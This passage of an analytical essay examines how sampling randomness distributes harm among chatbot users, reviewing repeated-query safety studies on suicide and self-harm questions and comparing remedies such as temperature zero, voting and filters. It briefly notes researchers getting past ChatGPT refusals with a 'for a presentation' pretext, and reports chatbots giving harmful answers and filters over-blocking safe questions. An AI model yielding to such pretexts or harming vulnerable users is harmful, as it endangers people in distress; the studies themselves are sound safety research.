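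The margin of 0.73 points measures how uncertain the average is, not how much the risk differs between requests. A harmful rate of 5.33% could mean that the model always fails on about one request in 19 and never on the others, or that it fails 5.33% of the time on every request. Repeating a refused request would achieve nothing in the first case, but in the second it would give a user an even chance of getting harmful instructions within 13 attempts.

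One of Anthropic's longer tests comes closer to repeated sampling. It runs 10 different conversations for each of 16 scenarios in which a simulated user asks for help with covert influence campaigns. The simulated user's messages also vary, so random sampling from the tested model does not explain all the differences among a scenario's 10 conversations.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of safe responses to difficult conversations drawn from real use. OpenAI says older tests had become too easy to show progress, so it chose cases that its earlier models had handled badly. It warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The rates therefore can't be multiplied by the number of users to estimate injuries. In another test, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts by an attacker.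 This measures risk over repeated attempts, but the attacker changes tactics after each reply, so the result isn't the risk of a single query.

An OpenAI update from August 2026 gives each model one score per subject. On requests about non-violent crime, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.997 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the default on ChatGPT's free plan, scored 0.990. OpenAI describes Sol as comparable to the model it replaced on most subjects because the differences weren't statistically significant. But two models with the same average score can expose different people to harm. If a new model fixed many small risks but began to fail every time on one rare question, the score might not change.

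Academic researchers also often collect only one answer to each prompt. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) define the unsafe rate as an average over K answers to each prompt, but their main comparison of models sets K to 1. That was enough for comparing averages, which was their purpose. Even outsiders can repeat questions, as the research institute RAND and the Center for Countering Digital Hate have both sent commercial chatbots the same questions many times.

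A developer that wanted to show how its model spreads risk could add the following to a system card:

- the number of answers per question, with the upper limit on risk for questions that never failed
- the query risk at several percentiles, and the share of expected harm from the riskiest 1% of queries, both weighted by real use
- the range of risk across different wordings of the same question
- the judge's error rates, checked against human labels separately for each subject
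- the chance of at least one harmful answer in a year, for a typical user and for a heavy one

The developer could publish percentiles without revealing the questions themselves. A list of the requests most likely to produce dangerous instructions would help people who want to cause harm. The developer has less reason to keep ordinary health questions secret, and a parent would benefit from knowing which medicines the chatbot most often gets wrong.

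## How much of the risk comes from chance rather than from the question

Outside researchers have repeated enough questions to give a first estimate of how much chance matters. In most of their tests, it mattered less than what a person asked, except on ChatGPT's website for the riskiest questions. Most of the tests concern suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, drugs or openly harmful requests, so they are better evidence of when chatbots refuse than of how often they get a medicine dose wrong.

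### An average can hide always and never

In October 2024, a team led by Ryan McBain at the research institute RAND asked each of three models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times per question. The journal *Psychiatric Services* published the results in 2025. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review by Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026). Thirteen clinicians had rated how dangerous a direct answer to each question would be, from very low to very high risk. Two researchers then marked each of the 9,000 answers as direct if it gave specific information related to the question.

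Petrova (2025) reports in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never directly answered a very-high-risk question. On high-risk questions, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%.

ChatGPT answered the only five high-risk questions 78% of the time on average, but that average doesn't show how much of the variance was due to chance. If ChatGPT had a 78% chance of answering each question, all the variance would be due to chance. But it might have always answered three of them, answered the fourth 90% of the time and never answered the fifth. The average would still be 78%, but chance would explain only about 10% of the variance.

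McBain's comments to journalists narrow this down a little. In Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?* (2025), McBain says ChatGPT answered one of the five questions every time. Coast Reporter's *Study says AI chatbots inconsistent in handling suicide-related queries* names three that it answered consistently. If "consistently" means every time, it answered the other two about 45% of the time on average, and chance explains between 10% and 58% of the variance.

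### Sixty prompts, twenty times each

*Fake Friend*, a 2025 report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, allows a tighter estimate. Researchers wrote 60 prompts that a vulnerable 13-year-old might send about self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, and substance abuse. They sent each prompt 20 times, at temperature 1, to the GPT-4o model then used in ChatGPT. They used the API, the connection that developers use to build a model into their own products. They read all 1,200 answers and labelled 638 (53%) as harmful. Only 36 of the 60 prompts produced any harmful answers.

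Those 36 prompts received 720 answers between them, so they failed 638/720, or about 89%, of the time. The group didn't publish a rate for each prompt, but these totals set limits on the role of chance. The total variance is

0.532 × 0.468 ≈ 0.249

Chance plays the largest part if all 36 prompts had the same failure rate. The within-query variance is then

(36/60) × 0.886 × 0.114 ≈ 0.061

or about 24% of the total. Chance plays the smallest part if 31 prompts failed all 20 times, one failed 14 times and four failed once each. It then explains about 3%.

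The prompt therefore explains at least three-quarters of the variance in this test. When one user got a harmful answer, another user sending the same prompt had between a 1% and 11% chance of getting a safe one.

Twenty answers per prompt are too few to show that the other 24 prompts were safe, since a prompt with a 5% risk has a 36% chance of producing 20 safe answers in a row. The choice of prompts also affects the result, because more varied prompts will explain more of the variance. This list includes both fairly innocent questions, such as one about foods that relieve stress, and requests that no chatbot should fulfil.

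### The same questions in March 2026

In March 2026, the RAND team put its 30 questions to five newer models again: GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout. The team sent each question to each model 100 times through the company's public website and 100 times through an API, for 30,000 answers in all. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the rate of direct answers for every question.

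Claude's website answered three of the five high-risk questions every time, one 3% of the time and one never, so its 61% average is not close to the rate for any single question. ChatGPT answered the five questions 18%, 24%, 30%, 34% and 97% of the time, so on the first four, one user would often get an answer when another user asking the same question did not.

For the websites, the variance in these published rates splits into the following shares. The riskiest questions are the 11 that clinicians rated high or very high risk.

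| Website | Direct answers, 11 riskiest questions | Variance due to chance, 11 riskiest questions | Variance due to chance, all 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 22% | 58% | 26% |
| Llama | 17% | 44% | 19% |
| Grok | 9% | 43% | 13% |
| Gemini | 47% | 22% | 14% |
| Claude | 28% | 1% | 4% |

Most values in the last column are lower because the full list includes questions about statistics and policy, which every website nearly always answers. Adding them increases the differences between questions and makes chance look less important. On the 11 riskiest questions, if one ChatGPT user got a direct answer, there was a 45% chance that the next user with the same question would not, compared with 1% for Claude.

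Sampling may not explain all of ChatGPT's variation. The researchers used a separate browser session for each run and turned off memory where they could, but they couldn't see whether the company was sending some questions to a different model or safety filter. Users can't see this routing either, but a developer can, and it would be easier to fix than the randomness of sampling.

Some of the variation may also come from the judge, GPT-4o mini. It agreed with human labels on 96% of a sample of 300 answers, but on only 90% of the high-risk ones. It can't have been making random mistakes on every question, because for many questions it gave all 100 answers the same label. Errors are more likely on answers that were partly direct.

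For some questions, a direct answer is what the user needs. For example, when asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Grok's website answered directly only 53 times out of 100, so a person asking for help could also miss out by chance.

### Which system a person uses

The RAND results also show large differences that aren't due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered one very-high-risk question directly every time through the API and never through Claude's own website. Cantor and colleagues found that, across all five models, very-high-risk questions got direct answers 25% of the time through APIs and 5% of the time on websites. Someone using another company's app built on the API may therefore face a much higher risk than someone using the same model on its maker's website, unless the app's developer has added safeguards.

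The version of the model matters as well. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, put the same 30 questions to three versions of GPT-5, again 100 times each. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash that they tested alongside the OpenAI models. Together with the two RAND studies, their results cover five OpenAI models reached through APIs:

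| Model | Direct answers, high-risk questions | Direct answers, very-high-risk questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 79% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.3 | 61% | 0.2% |

The three studies labelled answers in different ways, so small differences between their results mean little. But the same judge labelled answers from the first three versions of GPT-5, and the rate on high-risk questions more than doubled from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

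GPT-5.1's 14% average is also misleading, because the model directly answered one very-high-risk question 81 times out of 100 and the other five only once in total.

Stamatis and colleagues also tried a later set of 30 prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. On the self-harm prompts, 12% of GPT-5's answers were harmful, compared with 44% of GPT-5.1's and 29% of GPT-5.2's. Newer models aren't necessarily more cautious. The 2024 version of Claude never gave a direct answer to a very-high-risk question through the API, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered three of the six at least 90% of the time. OpenAI has since moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, so even the March 2026 rates may not describe what ChatGPT users get now.

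### Requests that flip

The tests so far repeated a few dozen questions. *The Instability of Safety* used 876 harmful requests, but repeated each one only 20 times per model, with five runs at each of four temperatures. The four openly available models were small by current standards. A judge model marked every answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. The flip rates for the five runs at each temperature were:

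| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 12% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 13% | 18% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 11% | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| 1 | 13% | 24% | 18% | 23% |

A flip rate can overstate the role of chance, because a single unusual answer out of five counts as a flip. At temperature 1, Llama flipped on 24% of requests, but only about 7% of its answers had a different label from the most common one for the same request.

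The flip rate also rises with the number of attempts. If a model gives harmful help 5% of the time and refuses otherwise, the chance of seeing a flip is 23% with five attempts and 64% with 20. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of attempts are therefore not comparable.

Many of the flips were between a refusal and partial help. The average flip rate across the four models fell from 25% to 11% when partial help counted as a refusal, and to 18% when it counted as full help.

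The judge also caused some flips. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, but the judge labelled the identical answers differently in nine of these cases. At least nine of the model's 81 flips at that temperature therefore came from the judge alone.

How much the answers varied depended heavily on the subject. The study called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. Of the 112 requests involving copyright, 89% were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. The self-harm result rests on only 15 requests, all from a list of openly harmful ones, so it need not conflict with ChatGPT's varying answers about suicide. RAND's questions include many borderline cases, such as requests for facts that a worried relative or a student might also want. The models RAND tested gave their most consistent answers at the two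 extremes of risk, and the small models' answers also varied most on borderline requests.

### Chance compared with wording

Two people with the same question seldom type the same words. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this matters. The researchers prepared four new versions of each of 370 harmful requests: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They sent all the versions to five models at temperature zero.

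No type of rewording was the most dangerous for every model, and when rewording had a clear effect, it usually made answers safer. But different requests got unsafe answers in different versions. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other version. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 15% of requests got an unsafe answer in the original wording, and 28% got one in at least one of the five versions.

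To measure the effect of chance, Zhou and colleagues sent each request five times in its original wording to two of the models, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. Although 98% of DeepSeek's repeated answers differed in wording, repetition did not change the answer from safe to unsafe for any of the 370 requests with either model. Rewording the request changed the answer from safe to unsafe for 6% of requests with GPT-4o mini and 9% with DeepSeek.

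The experiment ran the models at temperature zero, which removed most of the chance, so it can't show that wording always matters more than chance. In *The Instability of Safety*, the labels for 13% to 24% of requests changed across five runs at temperature 1, although those models were smaller and the labels included partial help. A fair comparison would repeat every wording many times at the temperature people use.

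The rewordings were also more drastic than most differences between real users' questions. Two English-speaking parents might phrase a question differently, but neither is likely to switch to Chinese partway through. But five versions are few compared with the 25 rewrites Angell and colleagues tried.

If wording does matter this much, some of the difference in risk between two users will come from how they phrased the question. That part is not lottery harm, but the users could not have known which phrasing was safer. A parent, for example, has no way to tell whether "how much" is safer than "what dose".

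### Mistakes that repeat

*Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* compares models' clinical judgement with that of experts. This comes closer to showing whether an answer is correct, which a refusal test can't do. ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 rated the appropriateness of 48 replies to someone with suicidal thoughts, and did so more than once.

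If the experts were right, the models were too lenient. ChatGPT rated 40 of the 48 replies higher than the experts did, Claude 39 and Gemini 36. The models' ratings were also fairly consistent, with a correlation between one round and another of 0.98 for ChatGPT, 0.99 for Claude and 0.73 for Gemini. On the usual interpretation, this correlation is the share of the variance that stays the same when the test is repeated, which leaves about 2%, 1% and 27% for chance.

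ChatGPT's and Claude's errors therefore resemble System A's, and asking again would not have revealed them. Gemini's ratings varied enough for a second try to be informative, but averaging many ratings would still have left most of the leniency.

The study is small, and rating someone else's reply differs from advising a patient. None of these tests included legal questions or checked whether a chatbot gives the right dose of an ordinary medicine each time it is asked.

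### What the tests leave out

The shares of variance from these tests don't apply to the two parents. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test, about half of all answers were harmful, so prompts could differ widely in how often they produced harm. When harm is rare, as in System C, chance accounts for nearly all the variance, however unevenly the risk is spread across questions. A study of ordinary medical questions would therefore have to report how concentrated the harm is, rather than shares of variance.

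People's real questions may also differ from those that researchers write. Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, from users who had agreed to this. A judge model flagged conversations with possible signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and clinicians read the flagged ones that Ash's separate safety filter had missed. They confirmed such signs in 80. Ash had still given details of a crisis service in 77 of these, so it failed in three, or 0.015% of all the conversations. The true number could be higher because the clinicians didn't read conversations that the judge hadn't flagged. Each conversation also happened only once, so the audit can't show whether the three users were unlucky or had written something that Ash would always mishandle.

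RAND's researchers also sent only single messages, whereas people in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also used its 60 prompts in conversations of up to two hours on ChatGPT's website, and 45 of them led to harmful answers. Through the API, only 36 had led to a harmful answer at least once in 20 attempts, so at least nine prompts failed only in conversation. Differences between the tests probably explain this better than chance does. When ChatGPT refused on the website, the researchers tried excuses such as saying that the request was for a presentation, and the website may have given the model different instructions. But chance could matter more in a long conversation than in a single exchange, because each reply depends partly on the model's earlier ones.

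No one in these experiments was at risk, so the results can't show how many injuries the answers would have caused. Some direct answers contain facts that are easy to find elsewhere, and some refusals leave a person in danger without help. To connect a chatbot's failure rate with actual harm, researchers would have to find out what users did after reading its answers.

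## Whether removing randomness reduces harm or moves it

If a model's random sampling gives one parent the right dose and another a dangerous one, the provider could remove the randomness. Both parents would then get the same answer, but it might be the dangerous one. The change could prevent injuries or only alter who suffers them, depending on which answer the model is most likely to give and how the provider removes the randomness.

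### Temperature zero

Suppose the dose is a single token, and the model gives the right number a probability of 99% and a dangerous number 1%. Temperature zero, which always picks the most likely token, then removes nearly all the risk. But if the right number has 40% and the dangerous one 60%, every parent gets the dangerous one. The query risk alone doesn't determine whether temperature zero helps, because if that 60% were split evenly between two dangerous numbers, the right number would be the most likely and every parent would get it.

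In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave a small open model, Gemma 3N E4B, the same safety-related requests many times at different temperatures. It failed in about 7.6% of answers at temperature 1, 6.8% at 0.7 and 5.5% at zero, so lowering the temperature from 1 to zero removed a little over a quarter of the failures. "Failure" is defined broadly and includes incoherent answers and answers that don't clearly refuse a harmful request.

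Broadwater then gave 90 other requests to four models. The failure rates of three of them, including GPT-4o, hardly changed between temperatures 0 and 0.8. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, failed in about 8% of answers at zero and about 3% at 0.8. Most of its failures at zero were incoherent text, and only 1.3% of its answers were harmful, so this doesn't show that temperature zero made it more dangerous. The choice of requests affected failure rates far more than the temperature did. At temperature zero, Gemma failed in 19.5% of its answers to these requests, compared with 5.5% for the first set.

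Setting the temperature to zero seems to improve consistency more than safety, since the average flip rate in *The Instability of Safety* was less than half the rate at temperature 1. Risk also still depends on how a user happens to word the question, which Zhou and colleagues found can turn a safe answer into an unsafe one.

### Reproducible computation

In September 2025, Thinking Machines published routines to remove the variation that remains at temperature zero when server load changes the rounding. They don't change which answers are most likely, so if the most likely answer is a dangerous dose, every parent who asks gets it.

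Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call a system deterministic if it always computes the same token scores from the same prompt and the same random numbers. They point out that such a system can still compute something other than what the model's design prescribes. Even a model that computes everything as designed can be wrong about medicine.

Full reproducibility is hard to achieve, even with settings designed for it. Qin and colleagues tested the modes that two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, offer for this purpose. Most configurations gave identical scores every time with one model, but all four gave different scores in some tests with another, Gemma 3 4B, for example when the server processed a prompt in pieces of a different size. A small difference in scores may leave every word of the answer unchanged. However, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources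 of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips also affect reproducibility, and that reasoning models are especially sensitive because a tiny early difference can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning.

A provider can make its answers reproducible without setting the temperature to zero, by storing the random numbers used in sampling. It could also use the same random numbers for everyone who asks the same question, so that one draw decides the answer for all of them.

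In System B, each of the 100 questions would then have a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer for everybody who asks it. There is a 37% chance that no question gets a harmful answer, a 37% chance that exactly one does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. The average number of harmful answers is still 1,000. Sharing the draw removes all the lottery harm but prevents no injuries on average, and it often turns System B into System A.

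### A majority vote over three drafts

A chatbot could also write three drafts and give the user the answer that at least two of them support. If each draft is independently harmful with probability p, the vote goes wrong in two ways. All three drafts may be harmful, which has probability p³, or exactly two may be, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The risk after voting is therefore

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

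The same calculation works for nine drafts with a majority of five.

| Risk of one draft | Risk after three votes | Risk after nine votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 35% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.9% |

Voting helps people whose question the model usually answers safely and hurts people whose question it usually gets wrong. With enough votes, every question with a risk below 50% almost always gets a safe answer, and every question with a risk above 50% almost always gets a harmful one. As the number of votes grows, the outcome depends less on chance and more on the question.

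Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured this on 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Taking a vote over 64 drafts raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered its accuracy on 56.6% of the questions, in one case by 47 percentage points. Llama-3-8B's average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, while its accuracy fell on 65.7% of the questions. A higher average can therefore hide losses on most questions. These small models gave wrong answers about two-thirds of the time, so the results are weak evidence about questions that a chatbot nearly always gets right.

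To try voting only where it helps, Bahuguna tested a rule that accepted the majority answer from the first eight drafts if at least six agreed, and otherwise voted over all 64. The rule saved computing but was no more accurate than always voting. When Llama's drafts agreed most, the majority answer was right only 28.6% of the time.

A developer who has a set of questions with known safe answers can check in advance whether voting will lower the average risk. Liu (2026) shows in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that two answers per question can be enough for this check. Three votes are certain to lower the average risk if pairs with one harmful and one safe answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two harmful answers. In System B, 1.98% of pairs are mixed and 0.01% are both harmful, so voting helps. In System A, no pairs are mixed, so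 voting changes nothing. The test assumes independent answers and many questions, and it does not guarantee that voting will help on any particular question.

When the question is about a dose, a majority vote among three drafts can be safer than the formula suggests, because the drafts may contain three different numbers. If there is no majority, the chatbot can tell the parent to read the packet. Writing three drafts also takes about three times as much computation as writing one.

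### A separate filter

A filter checks each answer before the user sees it. If it catches a share c of harmful answers, the risk of every question falls to

p(x) · (1 − c)

With c at 90%, risks of 10% and 1% fall to 1% and 0.1%. The total falls by 90%, and the gap between the two questions narrows from 9 percentage points to 0.9, but the first question is still ten times as risky as the second. Unlike voting, the filter lowers the risk even for a question the model usually gets wrong.

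The formula assumes that the filter works equally well on every question. A filter that compares doses with a published table might catch 99% of errors about common medicines and none about a drug that isn't in the table. If both kinds of question started with a 1% risk, the risk would fall to 0.01% for the common medicines and stay at 1% for the unlisted drug. Nobody would be in more danger than before, but risks that were equal would now differ by a factor of 100.

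Repeating the check doesn't fix a blind spot like this. In a test described in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), an AI judge checked coding work against a list of criteria nine times. On about 20% of the criteria, it was wrong more often than right, so the majority verdict was also wrong.

The risk also depends on what the chatbot does after the filter blocks an answer. If the chatbot shows a fixed message, a 60% risk falls to 6%. If it writes new drafts until one passes, the risk is about 13%, because each new draft is another chance for a harmful answer to get through. On a question that the model always answers harmfully, endless redrafting would make the filter useless.

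Filters use computing time and block some safe answers. The best recent figures come from Anthropic's filters against attempts to trick its models into giving dangerous help. *Exstill* (2026) reports that the 2025 version cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing by 23.7% and refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. The 2026 version adds about 1% to computing and refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month. Nobody has published similar figures for a filter against wrong doses, which would have to judge an answer's accuracy as well as its topic.

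Part of the saving comes from first using a filter that needs little compute and sending only the answers it flags to a better one. If each filter catches 95% of the harmful answers it checks, together they catch only about 90%, because the answers the first filter misses never reach the second.

Wrongly blocked answers are also spread unevenly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced Anthropic's filter, reports that the filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in a general chemistry test but 26% of those in an expert-level one. Larger filters made fewer such mistakes. Wrongful blocks remain a problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. A blocked answer about medicine can also do harm if the parent has nowhere else to look.

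### Whether fixed faults are easier to find

One argument for removing randomness, even when the total harm stays the same, is that testers can find a fixed fault more easily. Suppose a tester sends each of the 100 questions once, and the developer repairs every question that fails. In System A, the tester always finds the one bad question, and repairing it prevents all 1,000 injuries. In System B, the tester finds one failure on average, and repairing that question leaves about 990 injuries.

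Complaints from users have a similar effect. Suppose one injured user in 100 complains, and the developer repairs the question after each complaint. In either system, about 100 people get hurt before the first complaint. That complaint leads to the only repair A needs. In B, each of the 100 questions needs its own complaint, so about 10,000 people get hurt before the developer has repaired them all. Engineers may also dismiss complaints about B, because they will probably get the right answer when they try the question themselves. But if all of B's failures had one cause, a single repair might be enough.

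This comparison gives A and B the same total harm, but removing randomness from a real chatbot can change the total. Suppose ten people a month ask about a rare illness, and each has a 60% chance of getting an answer that hurts them. If setting the temperature to zero makes the harmful answer certain, everyone who asks is hurt until somebody finds the fault. If patients blame the illness rather than the advice, nobody complains, and the fault may last until the next yearly test. By then it would have hurt 120 people, instead of the 72 expected with randomness.

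Anyone who asks twice and gets different answers also has a warning that the model may be wrong. A developer can keep some of this benefit by testing at temperature 1 and answering users at temperature 0. But Liu cautions that answers may agree because the model repeats the same mistake, so a developer still has to check them against a trusted source.

One test per question is enough only if the answers are fixed, and setting the temperature to zero doesn't by itself guarantee this. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), Broadwater sent each request three times to each of four models at temperature zero, and 81.7% of the request-model pairs showed no failure. More failures appeared when the models answered each request up to 100 times.

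Reproducible computation makes the argument much stronger. If all users share the same random numbers, a tester can read the exact answer they will get and, if it is dangerous, choose different numbers and read the new answer. For a common question, this amounts to approving a fixed reply. The approval covers only that wording of the question and that version of the model, and saved memories or custom instructions can still change the answer.

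### Which moral view favours which remedy

The table shows the number of harmful answers under each remedy. The last column covers a single question that 1,000 people ask, where 60% of answers name the same dangerous dose.

| Remedy | System A | System B | Question with a 60% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Temperature zero, fully reproducible | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| One shared draw per question | 1,000 | 1,000 on average | 600 on average |
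| Majority vote over three drafts | 1,000 | 30 | 648 |
| Filter that catches 90% | 100 on average | 100 | 60 |

If no filter were available, someone who counts only total harm would choose temperature zero for a chatbot that combined System B with the 60% question, because harmful answers would fall from 1,600 to 1,000. Someone who wants equal chances would object that all the remaining harm would fall on people who ask one question. *Ex ante* contractualists would also object, because those people's risk would rise by 40 percentage points to spare everyone else a risk of 1%. The same objection applies to voting, but voting would raise those people's risk by only about 5 points.

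The view that the same question should get the same answer supports using temperature zero or a shared draw, even though a shared draw doesn't reduce the average number of injuries. The narrower duty to give a safe answer when one is known requires more than either, because the provider must make sure that everyone gets the safe answer.

If each injured user has an individual claim, a provider can't defend a vote by pointing to the people it saved. On the 60% question, 48 more people get hurt with the vote than without it, although nobody can tell which 48. The filter is much easier to justify to each person because it lowers everyone's risk of a harmful answer. The main complaint against it comes from people whose safe answers it blocks, such as the expert who asks about chemistry all day. The provider still owes compensation to the people the filter fails to protect.

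### When the lottery is no longer unavoidable

A provider could once say that giving everyone the same answer would make its service too slow. In 2025, Thinking Machines took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers reproducibly, compared with 26 seconds otherwise. *LLM-42* (January 2026) found that a single request for a reproducible answer could cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%, and suggested that this may be why providers used reproducible generation mostly for debugging and verification.

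By November, making answers reproducible slowed models down much less. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) produced reproducible answers with only 4 to 17% more time per token than normal. The method fixes only the few choices through which the batch affects the arithmetic, so the server can keep most of its fast routines. Without it, a change in server load alone changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The researchers tested two open models on a few kinds of chip, so a large provider might see a greater slowdown, but it can no longer assume that reproducibility is too slow to be practical.

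This doesn't mean every provider should switch off sampling, since identical answers may all be wrong in the same way. But a provider has to justify the risk it leaves in place. If it knows of a risk, or could learn of it at little expense, and a check would cost less than the injuries it prevents, then leaving the risk in place is a choice. A court would weigh much the same costs in a design-defect case. For a common fever medicine, a fixed reply costs little, so the provider can't reasonably call the injured parent's bad luck unavoidable.

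The excuse is stronger for a question that nobody foresaw and no table covers. Voting or temperature zero might make the answer worse, and a filter may have nothing to check it against. Even then, the provider can tell the user that another attempt might have produced a different answer.

Companies that build apps on someone else's model can't always set the temperature, and only the company that runs the servers can make the computation reproducible. But an app for parents can still check every dose before showing it, whichever model wrote the answer.
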